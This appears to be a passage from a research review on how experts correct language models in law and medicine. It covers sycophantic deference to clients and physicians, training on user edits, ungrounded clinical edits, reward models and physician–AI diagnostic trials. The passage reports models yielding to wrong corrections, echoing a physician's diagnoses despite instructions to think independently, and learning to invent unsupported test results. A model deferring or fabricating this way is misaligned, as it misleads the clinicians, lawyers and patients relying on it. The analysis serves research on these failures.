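One client claimed that his employer had underpaid his bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts, and the conversation supported every claim in its memo. But the memo treated the bonus as unpaid wages, as the client did, without first establishing whether any contract or policy entitled him to it. The memo scored 0.1 for handling the facts and 0 for resolving the legal issues. A lawyer who checked each claim against the conversation would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in what the client had said.

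Models did worse with clients who deferred to them or gave short, reluctant answers than with cooperative clients. Performance fell much less when clients challenged the model. In these consultations, missing information was therefore a greater danger than open disagreement, because a model could fill the gaps with assumptions.

The test used simulated clients, and none of the wrong input came from lawyers. A lawyer who pastes her client's account into a model gives it similar material, but she may have questioned the client first. In the invented deposit dispute, she could label "the paint was already peeling" as the tenant's claim, which may make the model less likely to treat it as proven.

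### How much a model should resist

How readily a model should accept corrections depends on how often the expert is right when they disagree. Suppose that one of them is always right, and that the expert is right in a share $p$ of disagreements. If $C$ is the model's corrigibility and $R$ is its resilience, the share of correct answers after the argument is

$pC + (1 - p)R$

The next table applies this formula to the results of Lopez and colleagues, using 26.3% and 93.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

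| Disagreements in which the expert is right | GPT-4o | GPT-5, no reasoning | GPT-5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 22 correct | 61 correct | 80 correct |
| 50 of 100 | 52 | 70 | 60 |
| 80 of 100 | 81 | 80 | 40 |

GPT-4o does almost as well as the expert, because it nearly always adopts her view. GPT-5 with reasoning is the best choice if she is usually wrong and the worst if she is usually right. GPT-5 without reasoning is best when she is somewhere in between, because it is better at telling good corrections from bad ones. The calculation is a rough guide, because $C$ and $R$ were measured on different answers, and the cases a model first got wrong were probably harder.

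It also counts only the model's final answer, while in practice the physician decides. If she wants a second opinion, a model that keeps its answer when she disagrees can still be useful, because she sees the disagreement and can order another test. The same behavior is a bigger problem when she is correcting a search plan or a draft, because she needs the model to work from her correction.

Lopez and colleagues recommend that physicians get a compliant model's diagnosis before entering their own, and treat a stubborn model's answer as a separate opinion instead of arguing with it. Physicians have to withhold their own view at first because models told to think independently still repeated a list they had already been given. The tenant's lawyer could likewise ask which version of the statute applies before saying which one she has in mind, then check the dates if the model's answer differs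 from hers.

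## Training models on expert corrections

An expert's correction normally affects only the conversation in which she makes it. For it to affect later conversations, the system has to keep it in a reusable form. In the invented deposit dispute, the lawyer replaced the amended statute with the version in force in March 2024. The system could keep her correction in four forms.

| Form | What the system or its developer would keep |
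|---|---|
| Stored memory | A note such as "check which version of the statute applied when the tenant moved out", which the system adds to later requests |
| Training pair | The model's memo and her edited version |
| Step label | A mark of "wrong" on the reasoning step that chose the amended statute |
| Scoring rubric | A criterion such as "applies the version in force in March 2024", for grading other memos |

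A stored memory changes what the model reads, while developers use the other three to change the model itself.

### Remembering a user's edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) describes CIPHER, a method that infers a user's preferences from her edits and applies them to later requests. It reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, although the users were simulated and their preferences concerned writing style. Giving the model the full edits instead takes more computation, because they can be long, and doesn't make her preferences explicit.

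A short note can leave out the conditions under which a correction holds. The Indian eye doctors who revised GPT-4o's answers wanted patients to fast for two hours before cataract surgery, not six. A memory containing only "two hours" would suit their patients but could endanger someone having a general anaesthetic.

### From an edit to a training signal

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare ways to train a model on drafts that users have edited. The simplest treats the edited text as the right answer and trains the model to produce it. This suits users who fix everything, but some fix only part of what is wrong. Preference learning assumes only that the edited version is better than the draft. It adjusts the model to maximise the average, over all the examples, of

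$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y') - r(y)]\big), \quad \text{where} \quad r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$

For each example, $x$ is the request with its documents, $y$ is the draft and $y'$ is the edited version. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training would write a given text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the original model, so $r$ is positive for a text that training has made more likely. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the original.

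Before training, the two models are identical, so $r$ is 0 for both texts and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of the lawyer's edited memo and halves that of the draft. With $\beta = 1$, the expression in brackets becomes $\log 2 - \log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 1.39$, and $\sigma$ gives 0.8. The objective therefore rises as the edited memo becomes more likely relative to the draft.

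If the lawyer changes nothing in a draft, $y'$ equals $y$, so the two terms cancel and the example has no effect on preference learning. The simpler method still trains the model to repeat the draft, including any errors she missed by approving it without reading it.

Misra and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Another model simulated users who edited summaries and emails to suit hidden preferences, such as bullet points. In the training data, some simulated users fixed everything they disliked and others fixed only part of it. The table shows how much editing new summaries needed, relative to their length, so lower is better.

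| Training method | Trained on thorough edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Edited text as the right answer | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both objectives combined | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Training on the edited text helped much more when the edits were thorough. Preference learning did better with partial edits, but with thorough ones its summaries needed more editing than they did without any training. On emails, preference learning beat training on the edited text with both kinds of edits, so neither method is reliably better. These tests provide little evidence about legal or medical corrections because the simulated users edited for style, not accuracy.

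Neither objective includes the expert's reason for a correction. If the lawyer corrects the statute and also changes "large" to "big", both changes count as improvements in the training pair. Unless the request gives the state and the date, the pair also doesn't show where and when the correction applies, and the model could learn to prefer the March version for every tenant.

### Edits based on facts the model never saw

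A correct edit can teach a model to make things up. Suppose a model drafts a discharge summary from notes that contain no blood results from the patient's last morning, and writes that her infection improved on antibiotics. The physician has seen the results, so he adds that her white cell count had fallen to 8.2. If developers train the model to produce his version from the same notes, it can learn to end such summaries with a reassuring blood count that has no source in the notes. It may then invent a plausible count for the next patient.

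*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined notes from 30,000 US medical encounters between 2023 and 2026, which an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. It estimates that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the AI product's input didn't support. This estimate is rough. A model used to detect these edits flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed 20 encounters and judged 80% of the flags correct, which gives 45.6%. The calculation leaves out any unsupported edits that the detection model missed.

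The team divides a clinician's changes into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that each have a single purpose, and classifies them in three ways.

| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change the medical content? | Clinical: "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Non-clinical: prose becomes bullet points |
| Does the model's input support it? | Grounded: adds a diagnosis found in the notes | Ungrounded: adds a result missing from the notes |
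| Would most clinicians make it? | Global: corrects a key event in the patient's stay | Personal: spells out an abbreviation |

The second question applies only to clinical edits. These include correcting facts, adding missing information, removing inessential details, and changing how specific or certain a statement is.

Real edits of this kind aren't public, so the team simulated them with MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records:

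1. Three small models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) read a patient's earlier notes and drafted the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay.
2. GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the medical content of the summary that a clinician had actually written.
3. GPT-5.5 then changed the style to match the clinician's, including layout and abbreviations.

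Nurse practitioners judged 25 of these edits, with three reviewing each one, and the majority considered every edit reasonable. But Qwen's drafts grew from 107 to 305 words on average, and busy clinicians would probably change less.

To find the usable edits, GPT-5.5 compared each draft with its edited version and the patient's notes, then listed and classified the individual edits. The team undid the ungrounded edits by removing additions and restoring deleted or replaced wording. A stricter filter also undid personal edits. GPT-5.5's grounding labels matched clinicians' judgments for 75% to 80% of the edits checked, but its labels of edits as global or personal matched for only 13 of 25.

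The team then trained each small model on the edited summaries, using the simpler method. The table shows the results for Qwen.

| Training data | Details from the clinician's summary included | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 90.0% | 3.39 |
| All edits | 33.1% | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits undone | 34.0% | 81.1% | 2.40 |
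| All ungrounded edits undone | 32.5% | 88.0% | 3.32 |

Training on all the edits nearly doubled the share of details the model included, but a quarter of its claims then had no support in the notes. Training with the ungrounded edits undone avoided most of that harm and kept nearly all of the gain. The gain held up partly because the team had removed unsupported details from the clinicians' summaries before measuring how many of the remaining details the model included, so ungrounded edits could add little to the score.

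Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten hospital stays and found the model trained on all edits less well grounded than the untrained model in eight of them. After the team undid the ungrounded edits, the trained model was better in three, equal in six and worse in one. But the result depends on the filter. With Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-5.5, only 83.5% of Qwen's claims had support.

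Undoing an edit that the available notes don't support also discards something a clinician knew, and some edits may look unsupported only because MIMIC-III lacks the relevant note. If physicians keep adding blood results from the last morning, the hospital would do better to give the model those results than to train it on the edits or discard the edits.

The stricter filter has a similar drawback. For Qwen and Llama, it improved grounding but reduced the gains in matching clinicians' summaries, so some edits that GPT-5.5 classed as personal were probably useful. It might also undo edits that follow a rule specific to one hospital. In law, a correction that is right in one state may be wrong in another, so a filter that kept only what most lawyers across states would write would remove much of what a local lawyer adds.

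### Grading each reasoning step

Developers can also use experts' judgements to train a reward model, which scores another model's output. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score the output as a whole, from process reward models, which score each step and so help locate an error. Developers can use the scores to guide further training or to help them choose between several answers.

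In an example from *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), step 5 of the reasoning contains an invented result for a tumour-marker blood test. Steps 8 and 9 rely on this result, but the final diagnosis, a type of tumour called immature teratoma, is still correct. A score based only on the diagnosis would reward this reasoning, while a label on step 5 identifies the invented result.

The team took questions from seven medical collections and had language models insert errors into correct reasoning. The 14 types of error included removing a safety check, altering a number and ignoring other possible diagnoses. Eighty-six physicians at Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 6,870 of the questions and tested it on another 6,500, alongside 20 models that it prompted but did not train. GPT-5.4 did best of those 20.

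| | GPT-5.4, instructions only | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 75.4% | 86.6% |
| Wrong steps detected | 79.0% | 75.7% |
| First wrong step detected | 83.0% | 92.3% |

The overall score averages the F1 scores for wrong steps and correct steps. Qwen detected slightly fewer wrong steps than GPT-5.4, so its higher overall score must come from flagging fewer correct steps as wrong. Qwen also had an advantage because the test errors were of the same kinds as those in its training. These errors were inserted into the reasoning, and models may make different ones on their own.

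The physicians' review improved the training data. Over three training runs, Qwen detected 76.7% of wrong steps when trained on the reviewed labels and 70.1% when trained on the labels without review. The share of entirely correct chains in which it flagged an error fell from 5.6% to 2.1%. Omissions were still hard for the reward model to detect, as they are for human experts. It detected only 53.4% of errors caused by skipping a necessary step and 68.8% of those caused by a missing safety check, compared with 97.5% of wrong numbers.

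Better error detection led to only slightly better answers. When other models answered each question 64 times, weighting the vote by Qwen's scores raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points. Choosing the answer by score alone did worse than an ordinary majority vote in five of six tests.

Preparing the labels removed some of the physicians' disagreements. On a sample of 5,763 steps, two physicians working independently agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a step was wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.69. Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 questions whose corrections failed this vote. Some of those corrections may have been mistakes, but in other cases the physician may have been right and the models wrong. The published data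 include the original judgements, so other researchers can check the dropped corrections.

### Writing a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer or a step. The tenant's lawyer might write one that gives credit for applying the statute in force in March 2024, treating the neighbouring state's case as persuasive, not binding, and weighing four years of wear. The first criterion is easy to check but would be useless in most other tenants' cases. A more general criterion, such as "applies the right version of the statute", would work in any state, but the grader would have to know which version is right.

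*FaithMed* (2026) uses general criteria of this kind to train a medical model. Its rubrics follow five activities in evidence-based medicine: asking a question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. A language model grades each step on the relevant activities. For example, it grades the first step on asking and a search on acquiring evidence. Once the medical model has retrieved evidence, the grader also checks how well it appraises and applies that evidence.

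The method then compares each step's score with those of other steps taken in similar circumstances and rewards the steps that scored higher. A mediocre search can therefore earn a reward if the alternatives were worse. A physician applying the same criteria could judge the search inadequate, but the comparison would discard that judgement.

The scores also depend on the grader. Ren and colleagues warn that results on open-ended medical tests such as HealthBench can vary with the judge that scores the answers. Human graders can also disagree, even when they share written definitions. In Jeong and colleagues' study, three nurse practitioners used the same guide to classify 25 edits. All three agreed on whether the edit was clinical in 21 cases, but on whether it was global or personal in only 16.

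Instructions to graders can also keep an expert's objections out of the training data. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), physicians chose the best and worst of three notes about a conversation with a patient, and these choices became training data. The physicians were instructed to ignore medically incorrect information in a note if it had come up in the conversation. This makes sense for a model that only records what people said, but the same choices would be poor training data for a model that recommends treatment, because physicians could choose a note as the best for accurately repeating a dangerous dose.

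## Results with medical reviewers and physicians

Researchers can most easily measure whether an expert and a model do better together when there is a known right answer. In medicine, they have asked reviewers to screen studies for systematic reviews that others had already published, and physicians to diagnose patients whose disease was already known. In most of these experiments, the expert saw the model's output and then wrote their own answer. The results are therefore better evidence of how experts use a model's advice than of how well a model uses an expert's corrections.

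### Screening studies and extracting data

In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a model called LEADS with clinicians. They built LEADS by training Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 633,759 examples from systematic reviews, publications and trial registries.

LEADS screens each study against the review's criteria for population, intervention, comparison and outcome. It scores each criterion as 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met), 0 (uncertain) or −1 (not met), gives a reason, and ranks the studies by their average scores. In the invented review of walking programmes, a trial that meets the intervention and comparison criteria, partly meets the age criterion and doesn't clearly report falls would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. The reviewer can see that the uncertain outcome lowered the score, and check the adverse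 events in the full report for falls.

Fifteen clinicians took part in the screening test, although the paper gives the number as 14 in one place. Each received ten review topics in their own specialty and, for each topic, chose up to ten studies that met the criteria from 30 candidates. They did five topics alone and five with LEADS's ranking and reasons. Two medical researchers also extracted data from trial publications, with LEADS's answers available for half of the tasks.

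| | Alone | With LEADS |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies found (recall) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Average screening time per topic | 580 s | 449 s |
| Extracted data correct | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Average time per extraction task | 113.9 s | 83.3 s |

The time saved is more impressive than the small gain in recall. The paper reports a 20.8% saving in screening time, but its averages give 22.6%. It also describes topic assignment as random in one section and the experiments as not randomised in another. If the assignment wasn't random, the assisted topics may simply have been easier.

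Wang and colleagues report that LEADS helped most with difficult topics. On topics that took more than 15 minutes, recall was 0.89 with LEADS and 0.76 without it. But they sorted the topics by how long people took, and using LEADS changed those times. A topic that takes 15 minutes with LEADS may be harder than one that takes 15 minutes without it, so the two groups may not be comparable.

Real screening is also much harder than picking ten studies from 30, where random choices would find a third of the relevant ones. A review team may have thousands of candidates, few of them relevant. The clinicians also saw only studies that a search had already found, and screening can't recover a study that the search missed. In a separate test, LEADS found 24.7% of the relevant publications with a single query and over 70% when the team combined ten queries.

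The experiment didn't test LEADS alone on the same screening task, so it can't show whether the clinicians improved on the model. There is slightly more evidence on extraction. When annotators checked LEADS's own output on other papers, it was right for 66.2% of study characteristics and 56.7% of trial results. The researchers who used it reached 85% accuracy across all four kinds of task. The papers and mix of tasks differed, but the gap suggests that the researchers corrected many of its errors. They said its answers needed checking and were useful mainly for finding the right place in a paper.

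The same group reported much larger gains with TrialMind, an earlier system based on GPT-4. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that TrialMind raised recall in screening by 71.4% and cut the time by 44.2%. In data extraction, it raised accuracy by 23.5% and cut the time by 63.4%.

These results come from two participants. Each worked on four reviews, two with TrialMind's ranking and two without, and picked the ten studies most likely to be relevant from the 100 candidates in each review. In two of the reviews, recall was the same with and without TrialMind, so the whole gain came from the other two. One unusually easy topic or careless work by one participant could have changed the result considerably.

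The 71.4% is also a relative gain, so it could describe a rise from 35% to 60% or from 7% to 12%. By the same measure, LEADS's improvement from 0.78 to 0.81 is about 4%.

TrialMind's searches found 78.2% of the studies included in 100 published cancer reviews, compared with 18.7% for a "human baseline". The baseline used terms picked by hand from the review question and expanded with a standard medical vocabulary, not the original reviewers' own searches. TrialMind also returned far more studies to screen. For immunotherapy reviews, it returned 22,084 and the baseline returned 958. An experienced searcher willing to screen 22,000 studies would probably also have found more than the baseline did.

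The extraction errors suggest that a reviewer should focus on checking results. In papers on immunotherapy, TrialMind was right for 95% of details about study design, 74% of those about the participants and only 42% of results. The team classified 76 errors in extracting results and found that 36, the largest group, were inaccurate values and only three were invented data. The inaccurate values often arose because a paper reported related numbers in several places, such as the number of people treated overall and the number with one type of cancer. A reviewer who checks only that the number appears in the paper would miss this kind of error.

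### Defining what the model should extract

Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *EVISTREAMS*, describe a platform that lets reviewers correct the instructions for extraction as well as the results. The platform, published in September 2026, gives them control at three points:

1. The system proposes a plan that groups the fields of the extraction form into stages. A reviewer approves, edits or rejects the plan before extraction begins.
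2. The reviewer tries the form on three to five papers and refines the definition of any field that comes back wrong.
3. Two reviewers check every extracted value against its supporting quotation, without seeing each other's entries. A third person resolves their disagreements.

Each field has a description, hints about where to look, rules and examples. One rule is to return the number of participants analysed, not the number enrolled. In the walking review, the reviewer could add a hint to look for falls among the adverse events and a rule to use the twelve-month count. These additions would apply to every paper, whereas correcting an extracted value fixes the result for only one paper.

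Kosuri and colleagues tested three models on 125 studies from completed reviews, using the same forms for each. The table gives F1 scores for the extracted values.

| Review topic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen for children after surgery | 0.842 | 0.845 | 0.851 |
| Tests for oral cancer | 0.741 | 0.758 | 0.763 |
| Antibiotics for jaw surgery | 0.896 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
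| Gum disease treatment in people with diabetes | 0.827 | 0.799 | 0.846 |

The team then removed the hints, rules and examples from the definitions, leaving only the descriptions. The full definitions did better in 40 of 51 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.049. Kosuri and colleagues conclude that extraction quality depends far more on how reviewers specify the fields than on which model they choose.

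That conclusion is too strong for the typical form. The median gain was only 0.014, less than the difference between the best and worst models on three of the four topics. The average is higher largely because of one form, which recorded details of the oral cancer tests. On that form, Claude's score fell from 0.724 to 0.247 without the extra instructions, and the other two models' scores fell by similar amounts. The average gain across the other forms was 0.023. Detailed definitions usually help a little and occasionally determine whether a form is usable. Trying a form on a few papers first is an easy way to find out whether it needs them.

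Part of the gain also comes from the system, which writes the first version of the hints and rules. The team refined the definitions on papers from the same reviews it used for scoring, so reviewers starting on a new topic might gain less.

An expert methodologist also checked 1,003 disagreements between the models and the published reviews, from a sample weighted towards the lowest-scoring fields. Only 30% were model errors. In 27%, the published value was wrong, missing or falsely marked as not reported. In another 24%, the original reviewers had followed an unwritten convention, such as converting a dose or reading a number off a graph. An expert can prevent some of these disagreements by writing the convention into the field's rules.

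Kosuri and colleagues have not reported a test with human reviewers. The final check may be weaker than it appears because both reviewers see the model's value before they enter their own, although they can't see each other's entries. If both accept a three-month count of falls as the twelve-month count, the system marks the field as "Agreed". Two reviewers who start from the paper alone are less likely to share a mistake.

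### GPT-4 as an extra resource for physicians

In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, not significantly higher than the 74% scored by those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A later trial by Goh's group tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and care. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. The physicians who used it still did no better than GPT-4 alone.

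*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that physicians can be willing to accept a model's advice. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest symptoms and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each of the first two, they read an answer that GPT-4 had generated in advance, and for the other two they could question GPT-4 themselves. They could then change their answers.

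Half the physicians saw a white man in the video, and half saw a Black woman with the same symptoms. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second. Both groups improved by about 18 points, so the advice did not widen the difference between them. Much of the improvement came from the first question, which asked what to do with the patient. Only 12% initially gave the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

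This shows that physicians will change their minds, but not that they can tell good advice from bad. A physician who accepted whatever she read would have done well on the first question. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days instead. Initially, 62% of the physicians had chosen this wrong answer, so the newer advice would have confirmed their mistake.

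The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4. The physicians had to read the heart tracing themselves, while GPT-4 received a written description that pointed out its subtle abnormality. Goh and colleagues think the description made little difference, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

### Separate opinions and a synthesis

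Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to get more out of GPT-4 by changing how physicians worked with it. They wrote instructions that made it act as a colleague with its own opinion, and tested two workflows. When the model came second, the procedure was as follows:

1. The physician read a case and wrote down her possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. She could use conventional resources but no AI.
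2. She pasted the case and her answers into the system. Its instructions told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering hers.
3. GPT-4 wrote a synthesis that listed where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, with comments on both.
4. She could discuss the case further, and then kept or revised her answers.

When the model came first, the physician pasted the case into GPT-4 and used its analysis while writing her own. The synthesis was optional.

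Seventy US physicians completed 254 cases between December 2024 and January 2025. The vignettes and the 19-point scoring scheme were the same as in the 2024 diagnosis trial, so the results can be compared.

| | 2024 trial | *From Tool to Teammate* |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 85% (model first), 82% (model second) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% |

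The 2024 scores are medians and the later ones are averages. The later paper's abstract gives 90% for GPT-4 alone, which is close to its median of 89.5%.

The physicians and the model each scored about as well alone as they had in 2024, but the combination did much better. This suggests that how they worked together matters, although the participants had also changed. In the 2024 trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

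It is less clear which part of the workflow helped. The synthesis is the most distinctive part, but the evidence that it helped is weak. Physicians for whom it was optional scored at least as well as those who were supposed to receive it every time, and GPT-4 left out the synthesis in 10% of the cases in which the model came second. A simpler explanation is that every physician saw GPT-4's full answer to the full case. A facilitator showed participants how to paste in the whole vignette, whereas the 2024 researchers had suspected that their participants lacked skill in prompting. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give some physicians the full answer without the synthesis.

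The 75% baseline is also imperfect because it comes from the first answers of the physicians who then consulted GPT-4. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes anything they would have gained from a second look at the case. The physicians who reached 85% had GPT-4 from the start, so a second look can't explain their result.

Some physicians did worse after consulting the model. Everett and colleagues looked separately at the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would most directly affect a patient. When physicians saw GPT-4's answer second, their score for these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Physicians who saw the answer first scored 8.9% better on them than those who saw it second.

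The second opinion was also less independent than the instructions called for. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Lopez and colleagues later measured this content steering in more models. When GPT-4 came first, it could influence the physician instead, since an earlier radiology study had found that people anchor on advice they see before forming a view. A system could keep both opinions independent by running the model on the case alone, in a separate conversation, while the physician writes her answer.

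### Advice during a consultation

In a consultation, unlike in a vignette, the physician has to ask for the facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to the conversation and makes suggestions during it. The paper appeared in September 2026, but the consultations took place in April and May 2025, and the assistant used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that made the assistant.

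Thirteen family physicians in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, also played by GPT-4o. The cases came from a set of 40 that the team had chosen for their difficulty. A computer randomly decided whether the physician had the assistant in each consultation. The assistant drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines to show a changing list of possible diagnoses, with questions to ask and examinations to consider. Without it, the physician had no reference material.

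Physicians submitted up to three diagnoses at the end of each consultation. These included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjusting for differences between physicians and cases. The gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The correct diagnosis came first in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference was not significant. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. Physicians can normally look things up, so the gain over usual practice may be smaller.

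The team also measured overreliance. A physician who makes the same mistake as the assistant may have copied it, or may have made it anyway because the case was misleading. The assistant therefore also produced suggestions during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the physician, which showed how often the two would agree without the physician seeing them. The table gives the unadjusted figures for the physician's first diagnosis.

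| Assistant's main suggestion | Physician agreed, suggestion hidden | Physician agreed, suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40.4%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Right | 47 of 73 (64.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) |

Seeing the assistant's suggestions increased physicians' agreement with them by 16.5 points when the suggestions were wrong and 17.6 points when they were right. The increases were similar, so on these figures the physicians' trust wasn't well calibrated. The physicians could still benefit overall because the suggestions were right more often than wrong.

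The evidence for overreliance is inconclusive, however. After adjustment, physicians' agreement with wrong suggestions was 17.0 points higher when they could see the suggestions, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8 points (p = 0.09), so the true effect could be very large or close to zero.

The assistant appeared to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by 43.9 points. In the easiest quarter, physicians did 7.7 points worse with it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they defined a hard case as one that unassisted physicians in the same study often got wrong. With only about three unassisted consultations per case, a few wrong answers by chance could make an ordinary case look hard and exaggerate the assistant's benefit.

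### Less experienced physicians and specialists

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how much a model helped physicians with different levels of experience. They first gave seven models the admission records of 158 patients with one of nine rare blood diseases, after removing the diagnoses. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, including the correct disease among its ten suggestions in 70.3% of cases.

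Twenty-eight physicians at the same Chinese hospital then diagnosed five cases each. Seven had just finished their residency, seven were attending physicians in other specialties, seven were attending haematologists and seven were consultant haematologists. They diagnosed each case three times: alone, after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and after seeing its reasoning and analysis.

The two less experienced groups improved significantly after seeing the suggestions, but the two groups of haematologists did not. The haematologists already scored well, so they had less to gain. The less experienced groups scored significantly lower than the specialists before seeing the suggestions, but not afterwards. With seven physicians in each group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the less experienced groups had caught up.

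Seeing the model's reasoning produced no significant improvement over seeing the suggestions alone. The physicians saw the suggestions first, so those may already have provided most of the available benefit.

Physicians were much less likely to improve when the correct disease was missing from ChatGPT's list. The odds of no improvement were about 46 times higher, but the confidence interval ran from 6 to 5,868, so the estimate is very imprecise. The result also follows partly from how improvement was defined. A physician counted as improved if the correct diagnosis appeared in her second or third answer, and a list without that diagnosis couldn't supply it. To measure harm, the researchers would have to count how often physicians gave up a correct diagnosis after reading a list that omitted it. They report that some answers got worse, but their analysis combines these with unchanged answers.

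All the patients in the study had a rare disease, but most patients on a general ward don't. A list that encourages physicians to consider rare diseases could lead to unnecessary tests there, which this experiment could not measure.

Combining physicians and models may bring only limited gains, because in these records the models tended to do well on the same patients whom the admitting physicians had diagnosed well (a correlation of 0.565 for including the correct disease in the top ten). A second opinion is most useful when it is right about the cases the first gets wrong. Physicians and models did each correctly diagnose some patients whom the other missed, though.

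### Comparing the pair with its better member

In these experiments, physicians with a model usually did better than physicians without one. None of the experiments showed that physicians with a model did better than the model alone.

| Experiment | Pair compared with physician alone | Pair compared with model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis trial, 2024 | +2 points, not significant | −16 points |
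| Later trial on treatment and care | +6.5 points | No better |
| Goh and colleagues, chest pain | +18 points | Not tested |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | +10 points | −2 points, not significant |
| Everett and colleagues, model second | +7 points | −5 points, not significant |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | +12 points | No significant difference |
| Yu and colleagues | Gain for less experienced groups only | Not tested |

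Yu and colleagues avoided comparing physicians and models directly. A model could offer ten diagnoses, which physicians rarely do, and physicians often write a cautious admission diagnosis even when they suspect something specific.

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that physicians working with a model and the model alone performed equally well. In the consultation study, the odds of a correct diagnosis for assisted physicians were 1.24 times those for the assistant alone, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 3.44. The physicians could therefore have improved considerably on the assistant's results or made them worse. Everett and colleagues scored only 30 answers from GPT-4 alone.

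A strong model is hard to improve on because it leaves few errors to correct. Suppose a model diagnoses 87 of 100 patients correctly, and a physician replaces five of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones. She then has to correct more than five of its 13 errors to be more accurate than the model alone. If the model is right about 95 patients and she again replaces five correct diagnoses, she would have to correct all of its errors just to match its accuracy. A physician who works with a better model therefore has to be more selective about when to overrule it.

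When a person has to make the decision anyway, improvement over the physician alone still matters, and the newer workflows did well on that comparison. In data extraction, a person and a model together may also do better than either alone, since LEADS's users seem to have corrected many of its errors, but that experiment didn't test LEADS alone on the same papers.

### Test cases and real patients

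None of the physicians treated a real patient during these experiments. Everett and colleagues point out that their vignettes supplied the history, examination and test results, which a physician normally has to gather. This probably favours the model, because someone has already chosen which facts to include.

The blood disease study used real admission records, and its results suggest how much the models depend on the person who wrote them. All seven models did poorly on the same four diseases. The records of patients with these diseases contained fewer terms that point to a diagnosis, and there were generally fewer publications about the diseases. Physicians also find them hard to recognise. Still, a physician who asks the right question and records the answer may improve the model's diagnosis before seeing any of its output.

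The simulated consultations came closer to ordinary practice because the assistant's only input was the conversation between physician and patient. But the physician could not order laboratory tests or scans, and the same kind of model powered both the assistant and the simulated patients. Real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly, which could make the work harder for both the physician and the assistant.

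The scores also don't measure harm to patients. In 12 of the cases in Everett and colleagues' trial, the physician made worse decisions after consulting GPT-4, but the score doesn't distinguish an unnecessary blood test from a missed emergency. The researchers say that anyone deciding whether to use such a system would need to know how often it makes decisions worse and how likely those decisions are to hurt someone.

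## Results with lawyers and law students

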